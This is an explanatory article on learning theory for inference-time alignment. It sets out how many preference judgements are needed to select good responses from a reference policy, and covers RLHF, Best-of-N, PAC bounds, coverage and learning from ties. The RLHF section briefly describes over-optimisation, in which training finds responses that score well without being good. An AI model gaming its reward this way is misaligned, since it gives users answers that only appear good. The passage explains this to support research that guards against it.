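# How much preference data it takes to improve a reference policy without a trusted reward model

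## The learning problem: a fallible model, labelled comparisons and no reliable score

A generative model takes a prompt and returns a response. For a language model, both are text. The model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Theorists call this assignment of probabilities a policy. Alignment, in the narrow sense used here, means turning a policy whose responses are sometimes good into one whose responses are almost always good, where a good response is one that the people who rely on the model would accept.

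The process starts with the reference policy, written π_ref. This is usually a language model that developers have pretrained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned on sample answers by human writers. It writes fluently on nearly any subject, but much of what it writes is wrong or irrelevant.

Suppose a firm uses such a model to answer customers' questions. On every question, one response in five is good, meaning that it solves the customer's problem, and the rest are useless or worse. (This is a stronger condition than one in five on average across questions.) Ten responses to a question will contain two good ones on average, but the firm can't tell which they are. It can pay its staff to judge responses to a few thousand old questions, but not every response to every new one. It therefore needs to know how many judgements to pay for before a program can pick good responses to new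 questions.

### Learning from human feedback in two steps

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Fine-tuning on demonstrations produces the reference policy, and two steps follow.

The first step fits a reward model. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, remove the final layer that produces words, and attach a layer that outputs a single number. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes this construction: a text goes in, a score comes out, and a higher score stands for a better response. Training the score on comparisons requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the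 Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then

P(annotator prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the function r that makes the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

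The second step optimises the policy against the fitted model, r̂. The policy writes a response, r̂ scores it, and a training algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts probability towards responses that score well. Score is only part of the objective, though. The new policy π maximises

average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). A response that the new policy produces ten times as often as the old one adds about 2.3 to that logarithm. With β at 0.05, it must therefore earn about 0.12 in extra reward to pay for itself.

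Ouyang and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from the reference policy to limit over-optimisation, in which training finds responses that score well without being good. *Secrets of RLHF* adds that the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which developers trained the reward model, because scores for other text have little training data to support them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) generally used β = 0.05 but lowered it to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, which benefited from the weaker penalty when smaller ones did not. In practice, then, the choice of β depends partly on how much developers distrust the reward model.

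A second family of methods, called inference-time alignment, leaves π_ref unchanged and uses the reward model r̂ only when a prompt arrives. The best-known of these methods is Best-of-N, which draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one that r̂ scores highest. It avoids the computation needed for retraining, but depends on r̂ as heavily as the first family does.

### What it would take to trust a reward model

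The true reward function, r*, is the unknown rule that determines how good each response is. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. Trusting a reward model r̂ means having a bound on how much r̂ differs from r* on the responses the procedure will choose among, and some reason to believe that bound.

Much of the theory of inference-time alignment starts from such a bound, commonly on the average of (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))² over responses from the reference policy. Given an upper limit on that average, the theorems guarantee a minimum level of performance for Best-of-N or some improvement on it. These results are useful to anyone who has the bound, but the firm has only judged responses. It would first have to use them to train a reward model of the stated accuracy, and the theorems do not address how many judged responses that takes.

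Even a small average error in r̂ can do harm. Suppose that r̂ scores 99% of responses correctly but gives its highest score to the remaining 1%, which are bad. A pool of 100 responses contains at least one of these bad responses with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Best-of-N then returns a bad response, because it picks the one with the highest score.

Theorists had proved sample bounds for RLHF under structural assumptions, such as a reward that is linear in known features. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) asked instead which sets of possible reward functions let a learner succeed with preference data and no outside reward model. The paper is a preprint, and they developed its first version in August 2026. They disclose that they later used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to make corrections, improve bounds, simplify proofs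 and help with the writing.

### PAC learning and the VC dimension

The definition of success comes from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. In its basic form, a true rule labels every point 0 or 1, and points are drawn independently from some distribution. The learner, an algorithm, receives m points with their correct labels and outputs a rule of its own. It has no access to the true rule or the distribution, but it is given a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate rules fixed in advance. The problem is called realizable if the true rule belongs to this class.

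The share of future points that the learner's rule may get wrong is ε, and δ is the allowed probability that an unrepresentative training sample makes the learner miss that target. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, defines the sample complexity as the smallest m for which some algorithm achieves error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution and every true rule in the class. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, and the firm repeated its whole exercise many times with fresh data, at most about one repetition in a hundred would produce a rule that errs on more than one case in twenty.

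The most obvious algorithm is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns any rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. In a realizable problem that minimum is zero, because the true rule is in the class and makes no mistakes.

As an example small enough to work by hand, suppose the firm can measure the share s of the manual's repair steps that a response covers. Suppose also that s varies continuously and that a response is good exactly when s reaches some unknown cut-off t. The hypothesis class consists of all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The learner sets its cut-off at the smallest s among the good responses in its sample. This choice fits every training label, so it is an instance of ERM. The learner's cut-off can err only by being too high, so its mistakes are the responses whose s falls between t and that cut-off.

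Now mark off the stretch just above t that holds a share ε of all responses. (If fewer than that lie above t, the error is below ε anyway.) A single training response in that stretch is enough to bring the error down to ε or less. All m of them miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), and this drops to δ once

m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 93 judged responses. No algorithm could do much better, because a general lower bound that Hanneke recounts, (1 − ε)/ε · ln(1/δ), is 88 for the same values.

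There are infinitely many cut-offs, yet 93 labels are enough to choose among them, so the number of rules in a class is a poor guide to how hard the class is to learn. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a better guide. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels.

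Cut-offs shatter any single point, since t can lie on either side of it. They can't shatter two points, because any cut-off that labels the lower point good also labels the higher one good. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Rules that accept everything between a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2, because no such rule can accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one. The class of all rules on the line has infinite VC dimension, and with that class even a million labels leave the label of a new point entirely open. Counting adjustable parameters is no substitute for the VC dimension, since a family of rules built on the sine function has a single parameter and infinite VC dimension.

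The classical theorem is that a finite sample suffices for every ε and δ if and only if the VC dimension d is finite. Hanneke settled how large the sample must be. Up to a constant factor the answer is

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

and he reached it with a majority vote among rules that each fit a different, overlapping part of the data. Plain ERM can need more, by a factor of log(1/ε) on the term in d. Dropping realizability costs far more than that. The learner then competes with the best rule in the class, which may itself be imperfect, and the ε in the denominator becomes ε², as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. At ε = 0.01 that multiplies the bill by about a hundred.

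### From a weak policy to a strong one

Hanneke and colleagues apply this standard to the firm's problem. They treat the reference policy as a weak learner, which produces a good response to almost every prompt with at least some fixed probability (one fifth, for the firm). The target is a strong learner, which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, returns a bad response to at most a fraction ε of new prompts. Learning theorists call turning a weak learner into a strong one "boosting". In alignment research, "weak-to-strong" also refers to a weaker model supervising a stronger one, which is a separate problem.

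For training, the learner receives prompts, several responses to each from the reference policy, and labels that reveal which of those responses are good. When a new prompt arrives, it receives fresh responses without labels and must pick one. It can sample from the reference policy but cannot see the policy's probabilities, and it is not given a reward model or an error bound. It is given a reward class R, a set of candidate reward functions, which is the one exception to the three researchers' statement that "Everything is learned from data". The theory assumes realizability, meaning that r* is in R. For this to hold, the firm must write down in advance a family of standards for good answers that includes its customers' own standard.

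Given R, choosing a good response can take far fewer labels than learning r*. The classification approach learns r* from the labels by ERM, with the number of labels governed by the VC dimension of R, and then chooses a response that the learned rule accepts. In the cut-off example, finding t took about ninety labels, but the firm only needs one good response out of ten. The response that covers the most repair steps is good whenever any of the ten is, wherever t lies, so the firm can pick correctly with no labels. A learner only has to find out which response beats which where R leaves that open. Hanneke and colleagues therefore replace the VC dimension with the alignment dimension, and prove that a reward class is learnable in their sense exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

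They describe their work as the first statistical learning framework "for the general alignment problem", to the best of their knowledge. The claim depends on the word "general", because *Beyond RLHF* (2025) had already formulated alignment as the statistical problem of learning a target language model from preferences, with an error guarantee that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n data points. It did so under an explicit assumption about how the preferences relate to the target.

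The nearest predecessor is *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* by Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025). They also place r* in a known reward class, treat a whole response as a single action, and count any one of many correct answers as a success. Their learner sees one demonstrated answer per prompt, while the firm's program sees several judged ones. Their bound grows with the logarithm of the number of reward functions in the class, so the class has to be finite. Hanneke and colleagues extend the setting to infinite classes and to training data from a policy that is usually wrong.

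*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) also extends PAC learning to alignment. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua let the learner sample requirements as well as examples, and ask whether success on the sampled requirements carries over to the rest. They start from the concern that the training objective may fail to express what people want. In the firm's problem, r* already expresses what people want, and the difficulty is to satisfy r* from a limited number of judgements.

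## How good the reference policy must be

However many judgements the firm buys, its program can only return a response that the reference policy wrote. If every response to a question is bad, the best selector in the world returns a bad one. Hanneke and colleagues therefore assume a minimum rate of success, called γ-coverage. Write q(x) for the probability that a single response drawn from π_ref for prompt x is good. The reference policy has γ-coverage, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1, if

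q(x) ≥ γ for almost every prompt x.

"Almost every" means that the prompts that violate the inequality have total probability zero under the distribution new prompts come from. The inequality can fail for a question that no customer ever sends, but not for a kind of question that makes up one in a thousand of the firm's prompts. The firm's model has γ-coverage with γ = 0.2.

### From coverage to slate size

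For a new prompt, the program draws a slate of k responses independently of one another. Each is bad with probability 1 − q(x), which is at most 1 − γ, so

P(no good response in the slate) = (1 − q(x))^k ≤ (1 − γ)^k ≤ e^(−γk).

The right-hand side falls to ε once k reaches (1/γ) · ln(1/ε). A slate of that length could use up the whole error allowance on slates with nothing good in them, which would leave no room for choosing wrongly among the rest. Hanneke and colleagues split the allowance in half. One half covers slates without a good response, and the other covers mistakes by the tournament that picks the winner. The slate then has to satisfy

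k ≥ (1/γ) · ln(2/ε).

For γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 this is 5 · ln 20 = 14.98, so k = 15. The chance that all 15 responses are bad is then at most 0.8^15, or 3.5%. This is below the 5% allowed because the formula uses e^(−γ), which is larger than 1 − γ, so 14 responses would be enough. Ten responses would leave a 10.7% chance that all are bad, which exceeds the entire 10% allowance even before the program chooses among them.

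Reducing γ raises k much more than reducing ε does. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises k from 15 to 27, while cutting γ from 0.2 to 0.02 raises it from 15 to 150. A longer slate also makes training more work, because the staff must judge all k responses in each training example and the known upper bound on the number of examples grows with k².

To set k, the firm needs a lower bound on γ, which is hard to get from judged slates. The slates give a good estimate of the average of q(x) over prompts, but no finite number of them can rule out a rare kind of question for which q(x) is zero.

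### Prompts the model can't answer

Suppose that coverage fails on a fraction p of prompts. Then q(x) could be zero on all of them, in which case every slate for those prompts contains only bad responses. Any selector errs on every one of those prompts, so its overall error is at least p. More training data, a longer slate, or even perfect knowledge of r* wouldn't help. If 5% of the firm's questions concern a product that came out after the model's training, and the model never answers them correctly, the firm can't promise an error rate below 5%.

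Coverage can also fail more mildly, with q(x) positive but below γ. A selector that knew r* would fail only when the slate held nothing good, so for any reference policy the lowest possible error is

the average over prompts of (1 − q(x))^k.

The selector may often have no good response to choose from, even if the average of q(x), the probability that a response to question x is good, looks adequate. For example, suppose two models are both right in one response out of five. The first has q(x) = 0.2 on every question, while the second is always right on a fifth of the questions and never right on the others. With 15 responses per question, the selector has no good response 3.5% of the time with the first model and 80% of the time with the second. Sampling 15,000 responses per question would not reduce the second model's 80%.

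The guarantee weakens gradually if coverage does not hold on "almost every" prompt. The proof uses coverage only to bound the chance that every response in the slate is bad. If coverage fails on a fraction p of prompts, that chance rises by at most p, and the guaranteed error goes from ε to p + ε. For a firm where coverage fails on 1% of questions, the guaranteed error rises by about one percentage point.

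### Coverage relative to a better policy

Much of the literature allows graded rewards, where no line separates good responses from bad ones. It then compares π_ref with a comparison policy π*, which can be any policy whose quality the learner would like to match. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the gap between the two by the concentrability coefficient, which they call the coverage coefficient:

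C(x) = the average, over responses y drawn from π*, of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

The ratio is how many times as often π* produces y as π_ref does. If the two policies give the same distribution of responses to a prompt, C(x) is 1. Subtracting 1 from C(x) gives the χ²-divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are (Huang and colleagues define it with an extra factor of ½). Huang and colleagues' bounds on how far Best-of-N falls short of π* grow with C(x).

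In the binary case there is an obvious choice of π*: keep drawing from π_ref until a good response turns up, and return that. This policy gives each good response the probability π_ref(y|x)/q(x) and gives bad responses none. The ratio π*/π_ref is therefore 1/q(x) for everything π* ever produces, and so is its average:

C(x) = 1/q(x).

So γ-coverage is equivalent to C(x) ≤ 1/γ for almost every prompt. For the firm, C(x) is 5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other policy that returns only good responses has a smaller coefficient, but a more selective policy has a larger one. For example, if the firm's model has two good responses to a question, each with probability 0.1, and π* always returns the first, the coefficient is 10.

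Uniform coverage is a stricter measure. Its coefficient, C_∞(x), is the largest value of the ratio over all responses, whereas C(x) is an average. The two are equal for the policy that keeps drawing until it finds a good response, because the ratio is constant. For other policies, they can differ greatly. Suppose π_ref gives response A half the time and response B once in a million draws, while π* gives A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1% of the time. The ratio for B is 1,000, so C_∞ is 1,000, but C is only about 3 because π* rarely gives B. Huang and colleagues point out that softmax policies, which turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, can have an exponentially large C_∞ while C stays small.

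Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a third measure, the E_M-divergence. For a chosen number M it is

E_M = the average, over responses y drawn from π_ref, of max(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − M, 0).

E_M is the share of π*'s probability that exceeds a cap, where the cap for each response is M times its probability under π_ref. Suppose someone imitates π* by drawing responses from π_ref and keeping one. To keep the probability of every event within ε of its probability under π*, they need at least M draws, where M is the value at which E_M falls to ε. The table gives all three measures for the firm's model and for the example with the rare response B.

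| Measure | π* returns only good responses, q(x) = 0.2 | π* returns the rare response B 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| C_∞ | 5 | 1,000 |
| C | 5 | 3.0 |
| E_M at M = 2 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| E_M at M = 5 | 0 | 0.001 |

In the right-hand column, a learner that gives up on B misses a thousandth of π*'s behavior. C_∞ greatly overstates this loss, while E_M reflects its actual size. Sriraman and Block also consider C(x) somewhat arbitrary, because it suits theories that use a reward model's squared error but they see no independent reason to prefer it. With binary rewards and the good-only π*, the choice of measure matters little, since each is a simple function of q(x).

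These measures apply to one prompt at a time and can be combined across prompts in different ways. The γ-coverage condition uses the worst prompt, ignoring a set of probability zero. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) averages over prompts instead. Its coverage profile, Cov_N, is the probability that a random prompt and a response drawn from π* have a ratio of N or more. The paper proves that Best-of-N succeeds with about N samples if and only if this profile is good, provided the selector has the task's true reward. With averaging, prompts that the model can't answer add to the error in proportion to their frequency, much as p did above.

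Chen and colleagues also found that a model's average loss in predicting the next word, the usual measure in pretraining, can be a poor guide to coverage. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. The version of a model with the lowest loss may therefore be a worse reference policy than an earlier version.

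### When exploration can replace coverage

So far π_ref has been the only source of responses. A learner that can request new judgements during training, on responses from its own updated policies, has another way to find good ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, asks which is better, refits the policy and starts again. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that repeating these steps isn't enough to ensure that the learner finds good responses.

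The counterexample has only two possible responses, and its reference policy rarely produces the better one. For up to ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is again the weight of the KL penalty, there is a constant probability that every policy Online DPO has produced falls short of the best achievable objective by at least 1/8. This happens because the learner never samples the better response, so it gets no comparisons showing that the response is better. At β = 0.01, the bound is about 134,000 comparisons.

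Their own algorithm, XPO, changes two things. It draws one response of each pair from π_ref rather than from the current policy, and it adds a term to the training objective that lowers the probability of responses π_ref already gives. Probability moves towards responses the learner has not tried. If an untried response turns out to be good, the learner has gained something, and if it turns out to be bad, the comparison corrects the mistake. The number of comparisons that XPO needs for an error of ε grows, up to logarithmic factors, like

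C_cov · log|Π| / ε²,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C_cov, the coverability coefficient, is a uniform coefficient like C_∞, taken over all candidate policies, but it measures them against the best possible sampling distribution instead of against π_ref. In the two-response example, a fair coin is a good enough sampling distribution to make C_cov at most 2, however rarely π_ref gives the better response.

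The result assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the set of candidate policies contains the optimal one, and that no candidate's probability for any response differs from π_ref's by more than a fixed factor. The error bound also contains a factor e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 400 for R = 3, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square. Xie and colleagues regard the factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

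XPO may also take too much computation, because its training objective is non-convex and nobody knows whether an algorithm can minimise it in reasonable time. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) showed that some computational burden of this kind is unavoidable. It studied policies that reweight π_ref by the exponential of a linear score, and algorithms that access the model only by sampling from it. The number of responses any such algorithm must draw is at least of the order of C_∞ for the optimal policy or e^(R/β), whichever is smaller. Exploration therefore reduces the number of judgements needed but not the number of responses sampled. This suits a laboratory with an automatic proof checker and a lot of computing power. The firm can't use exploration in the setting of Hanneke and colleagues, because π_ref writes every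 response there.

### How often base models succeed

Whether γ-coverage is a reasonable assumption is partly an empirical question. Researchers have measured success rates mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Their usual statistic is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) writes it as the average of 1 − (1 − q(x))^k, so the lowest possible error of any selector is 1 − pass@k.

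*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements. It compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a response when an automatic check accepts it. The base models were sampled at values of k up to 1,024. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems. The RLVR versions were well ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version at k = 128. RLVR thus improved average accuracy but reduced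 coverage at large k, which matters when choosing a π_ref to select from.

Some of those successes could be lucky guesses, because the check covers only the final answer. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the 25 school-level problems that the base model got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one response reached the answer by correct reasoning. The same was true of 5 out of 6 hard competition problems, with one unclear case left out.

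One correct response in a thousand is still very weak coverage. A problem with q(x) = 0.005 will almost certainly yield a correct answer in 1,024 samples, yet γ = 0.005 would require slates of 600 to meet the firm's target. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) also criticises large values of k, because enough attempts will hit the right answer by chance when answers are single numbers. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of responses are correct. If τ is set to γ, Cover@τ is the share of prompts on which γ-coverage holds, and p is the share on which it fails. Applying the theory requires this statistic, but most studies don't report it.

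Their figures allow a rough check of whether success is spread evenly across problems. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports results on 441 hard geometry problems. On average, 24.17% of single responses were correct, which is better than the firm's one in five. If every problem had that success rate, 16 samples would contain a correct response for 98.8% of the problems. The actual figure was 68.93%, so success was uneven, and nearly a third of the problems had no correct response among 16. Going from 8 samples to 16 had added fewer than nine points. The study's learned selector also often failed to pick a correct response when there was one, and got about 38% of the problems right with either 8 or 16 samples.

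Small changes in a task can take a model from good coverage to none. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested arithmetic in 320 combinations of model, operation, number base and number of digits. The model it calls R1-1.5B solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, so it could solve nearly every problem some of the time. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model solved nothing in 32 attempts at each problem. In 235 of the 320 combinations, 32 attempts were enough to solve every problem. Base-7 multiplication was the worst case, with an average of 40% of problems unsolved.

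However, a count of zero doesn't establish that q(x) is zero. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems on which a model had produced no correct answer in 128 attempts, then drew 128 new attempts at each. The new attempts solved about 19% of the problems. Even a problem with a success rate of 1 in 200 will yield no correct answer in 128 attempts more than half the time. The way problems are selected can also produce a count of zero. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) lists eight problems with no correct response from the base model in 128 attempts, but each was on the list partly because the model had failed all 16 attempts at it. The same model solved two of the eight when it was made to begin its response with the word "Alright".

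The sampling method also matters, because π_ref includes the settings that turn a model's probabilities into text. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) examined problems that six random samples had failed to solve, across twelve model-benchmark pairs. Six responses produced by deterministic rules, using the same amount of compute, solved between 10% and 29% of them. A firm that finds poor coverage should probably vary the prompt's wording and the sampling settings before rejecting the model.

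If q(x) is tiny, it also causes problems during training. Zhou calculates that for a problem with a success rate of 1%, a group of eight responses contains no correct one 92% of the time. The firm's staff would then judge eight tied responses without learning which kind is better. Zhou uses the same arithmetic to explain why RLVR loses coverage. Rare correct responses seldom appear in the training groups, so training doesn't reinforce them, and updates from other problems make them even less likely. This explanation relies on an idealised model with one correct and one incorrect mode, but in Zhou's experiments the coverage losses did occur on problems with low but non-zero success rates.

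The remaining remedy is to bring in good responses from elsewhere. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's responses, can extend the range of problems it solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a more targeted version, which uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability, supplies a teacher's guidance on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. It raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The teacher has to be able to solve the problems, so the coverage requirement now applies to the teacher instead of the firm's model.

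## What the learner sees and what it must return

With coverage, most slates contain a good response. How hard it is to pick out depends on what information the training judgements provide and what counts as success. Hanneke and colleagues specify both in one definition.

### The definition, choice by choice

They call a reward class R alignment learnable if a single algorithm satisfies these conditions:

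1. For every γ, ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a finite minimum slate size k₀.
2. For every slate size k from k₀ upwards, there is a finite minimum number of training examples m₀, which may depend on k, ε and δ.
3. For every reward function r* in R, every distribution of prompts, every reference policy with γ-coverage and every m ≥ m₀, the algorithm turns m judged slates into a selector. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and the algorithm's own random choices, this selector picks a good response from a new slate with probability at least 1 − ε.

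Because the algorithm is fixed before the targets are, a firm that wants a lower error rate can't switch methods and has to buy longer slates and more judgements. The guarantee must also hold for every slate length k above the minimum, so extra responses can't make success impossible. The number of training examples, m₀, doesn't depend directly on γ, so a weaker reference policy raises it only by requiring longer slates.

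The reward function, the prompts and the reference policy come last in the definition, so m₀ must be large enough for the worst combination of the three. This lets the firm set its budget before it knows anything about its customers. If m₀ could depend on them, every reward class over text would count as learnable, because there are only countably many texts. Under any fixed distribution, a program that memorised judged responses would eventually have stored nearly everything it would encounter, but nobody could work out in advance how many examples that would take.

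The 1 − ε in the last condition is an average over prompts and slates, so success, unlike coverage, doesn't have to hold on almost every prompt. With ε = 0.1, the firm's selector could fail on every question about refunds and still meet the target if those questions made up only 5% of the total and it did well enough on the rest.

### What a judged slate reveals

Hanneke and colleagues describe their training data as preference data, but each example contains more than preferences. For a slate z, made up of a prompt x and responses y₁, …, y_k, they define the acceptance set of a reward function r as

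A_r(z) = {j : r(x, y_j) = 1},

which is the list of positions that hold good responses. The learner sees this list for r* on every training slate.

A strict ranking of 15 responses from best to worst wouldn't show where the good ones stop, since all 15 might be good, or none. If the ranking allows ties, responses with equal rewards share a rank, so the boundary is visible whenever the slate contains both good and bad responses. Of the 32,768 possible sets of acceptable responses, only the full set and the empty set would produce the same ranking.

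The difference is much larger on pairs. When the firm's model writes two responses to a question, both are bad 64% of the time and both are good 4% of the time. An annotator who only compares them would report a tie in 68% of cases, without revealing whether both responses were good or both were bad.

### Two responses and a tie option are enough

The published learning procedure makes little use of the acceptance sets. From each training slate, it picks two responses at random and gets one of three labels: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. It discards the ties and uses the remaining mixed pairs to train a comparator, a rule that takes a prompt and two responses and picks a winner. For a new prompt, the procedure applies the comparator to every pair in the slate and returns a response with the most wins.

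The learner therefore does not use the other 13 judgements on each of the firm's training slates. Responses to the same prompt are independent draws from π_ref, so a random pair from a slate of 15 has the same distribution as two responses drawn without the other 13. The firm could draw two responses per training question, ask its staff which is better or whether the two tie, and get the same guarantee from the same number of questions. It would still need slates of 15 for new questions.

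The same reward classes are learnable with this weaker feedback. When the alignment dimension is finite, the procedure succeeds with pairs and ties. Hanneke and colleagues prove that when it is infinite, even a learner with full acceptance sets fails, so a learner with less information fails too.

Discarding ties hardly affects the bound, even when they make up 68% of the data. Let μ be the probability that a random pair is mixed. Out of m training pairs, about μm remain, and the comparator's error rate on mixed pairs shrinks roughly like 1/(μm). Since only a fraction μ of new pairs is mixed, its error rate over all pairs shrinks roughly like 1/m, whatever μ is.

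Ties carry information, but the procedure doesn't need it. In the cut-off example, a tie between a response that covers 40% of the repair steps and one that covers 70% rules out every cut-off in between. Practitioners often discard ties too. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that DPO requires a clear winner in each pair, and criticises throwing away judgements that were expensive to collect.

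The theorem requires that annotators can report ties, and preference data with ties may be hard to find. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports having no human-annotated data of this kind, because collecting it is expensive and slow.

### When annotators must choose

Suppose the firm's annotation form has no tie button. Staff choose correctly between a good response and a bad one, but they must also name a winner when both are good or both are bad. The learner then receives a winner for every pair and can't identify which labels to discard.

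The theorem no longer applies, because it relies on a result about partial rules, which are undefined at some points. A reward function defines a partial rule on pairs, which picks a winner for mixed pairs and is undefined for ties. Under the definition of realizability in *Comparative Learning* (2022), the probability that a labelled example falls where the true rule is undefined must be zero. In the firm's data, 68% of labelled examples would fall there.

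Agnostic learning, which drops realizability and compares the learner with the best rule in the class, doesn't restore the guarantee. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, proves that about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough, where d is the VC dimension of the partial class. But an undefined value counts as an error in that setting, so the comparison rule that r* defines has an error rate of 68% on the firm's forced choices. If no other rule in the class does better, the theorem guarantees only an error rate of at most 68% plus ε, which is worse than the 50% from tossing a coin. A different reference policy wouldn't help, because two independent responses tie with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below one half.

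The firm also can't simply choose the comparator that agrees with its staff most often. Suppose staff break ties by picking the longer response, and the good response in every mixed pair is the shorter one. A comparator that always picks the longer response then agrees with 68% of the labels but gets every mixed pair wrong, while one that gets every mixed pair right and guesses on ties agrees with only 66%.

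The learner can still succeed despite forced choices if R is finite. It can discard every reward function that ranks some training pair the opposite way from the staff. It never discards r*, which ranks only mixed pairs, because the staff get those right. If two functions often rank pairs in opposite ways, at least one of them is soon discarded, because the staff's choice on any such pair contradicts one of them. With enough data, on most new slates no remaining function reverses any of r*'s rankings, so the responses each function rates as good either include all of r*'s good responses or are all among them. The learner can therefore take the remaining function that rates the fewest responses in the slate as good (but at least one) and return one of those responses. The number of pairs required grows with the size of R, so this argument doesn't cover infinite classes.

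Hanneke and colleagues leave learning from forced binary preferences as an open problem. In their formulation, rewards are graded, and the learner sees two responses per prompt and a label for the preferred one. One obstacle they name is defining the quality of the reference policy, since γ-coverage requires each response to be either good or bad. Real annotators also pick the wrong winner in some mixed pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for such errors while this framework doesn't.

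### Selecting a response or writing one

The selector returns a number from 1 to k, the position of its chosen response in the slate. Hanneke and colleagues chose selection over a program that writes its own response to a prompt, as a model trained with RLHF does, because such a program would have no connection to π_ref. Practical methods keep that connection through the KL penalty, so that the new policy retains π_ref's fluency and broad knowledge.

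Selection is similar to RLHF. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective only reweights responses that the base model can already produce. With a binary reward, this policy multiplies the odds of a good response by e^(1/β) and leaves the relative frequencies among good responses unchanged. If the firm knew r* and set β at 0.25, its model would go from 20% good responses to 93%. Selection takes more computation per question, because the firm's program has to draw 15 responses and make 105 comparisons each time.

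Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study the alternative, in which the learner must name a correct answer without a reference policy. Their results suggest a mathematical reason to prefer selection. The VC dimension of a class equals the largest VC dimension of any of its finite subclasses, and most dimensions in learning theory share this property. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if each prompt has finitely many correct answers but no single limit covers all prompts, no dimension with this property is finite for exactly the learnable classes, even when training reveals every correct answer.

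The alignment dimension has the same property, and it does determine whether selection is learnable, however many responses can be good. Slates from a reference policy with coverage therefore remove an obstacle that outright prediction can't avoid. They make learnability easier to characterise, but this doesn't mean that selection always needs fewer judgements.

### Four measures of success

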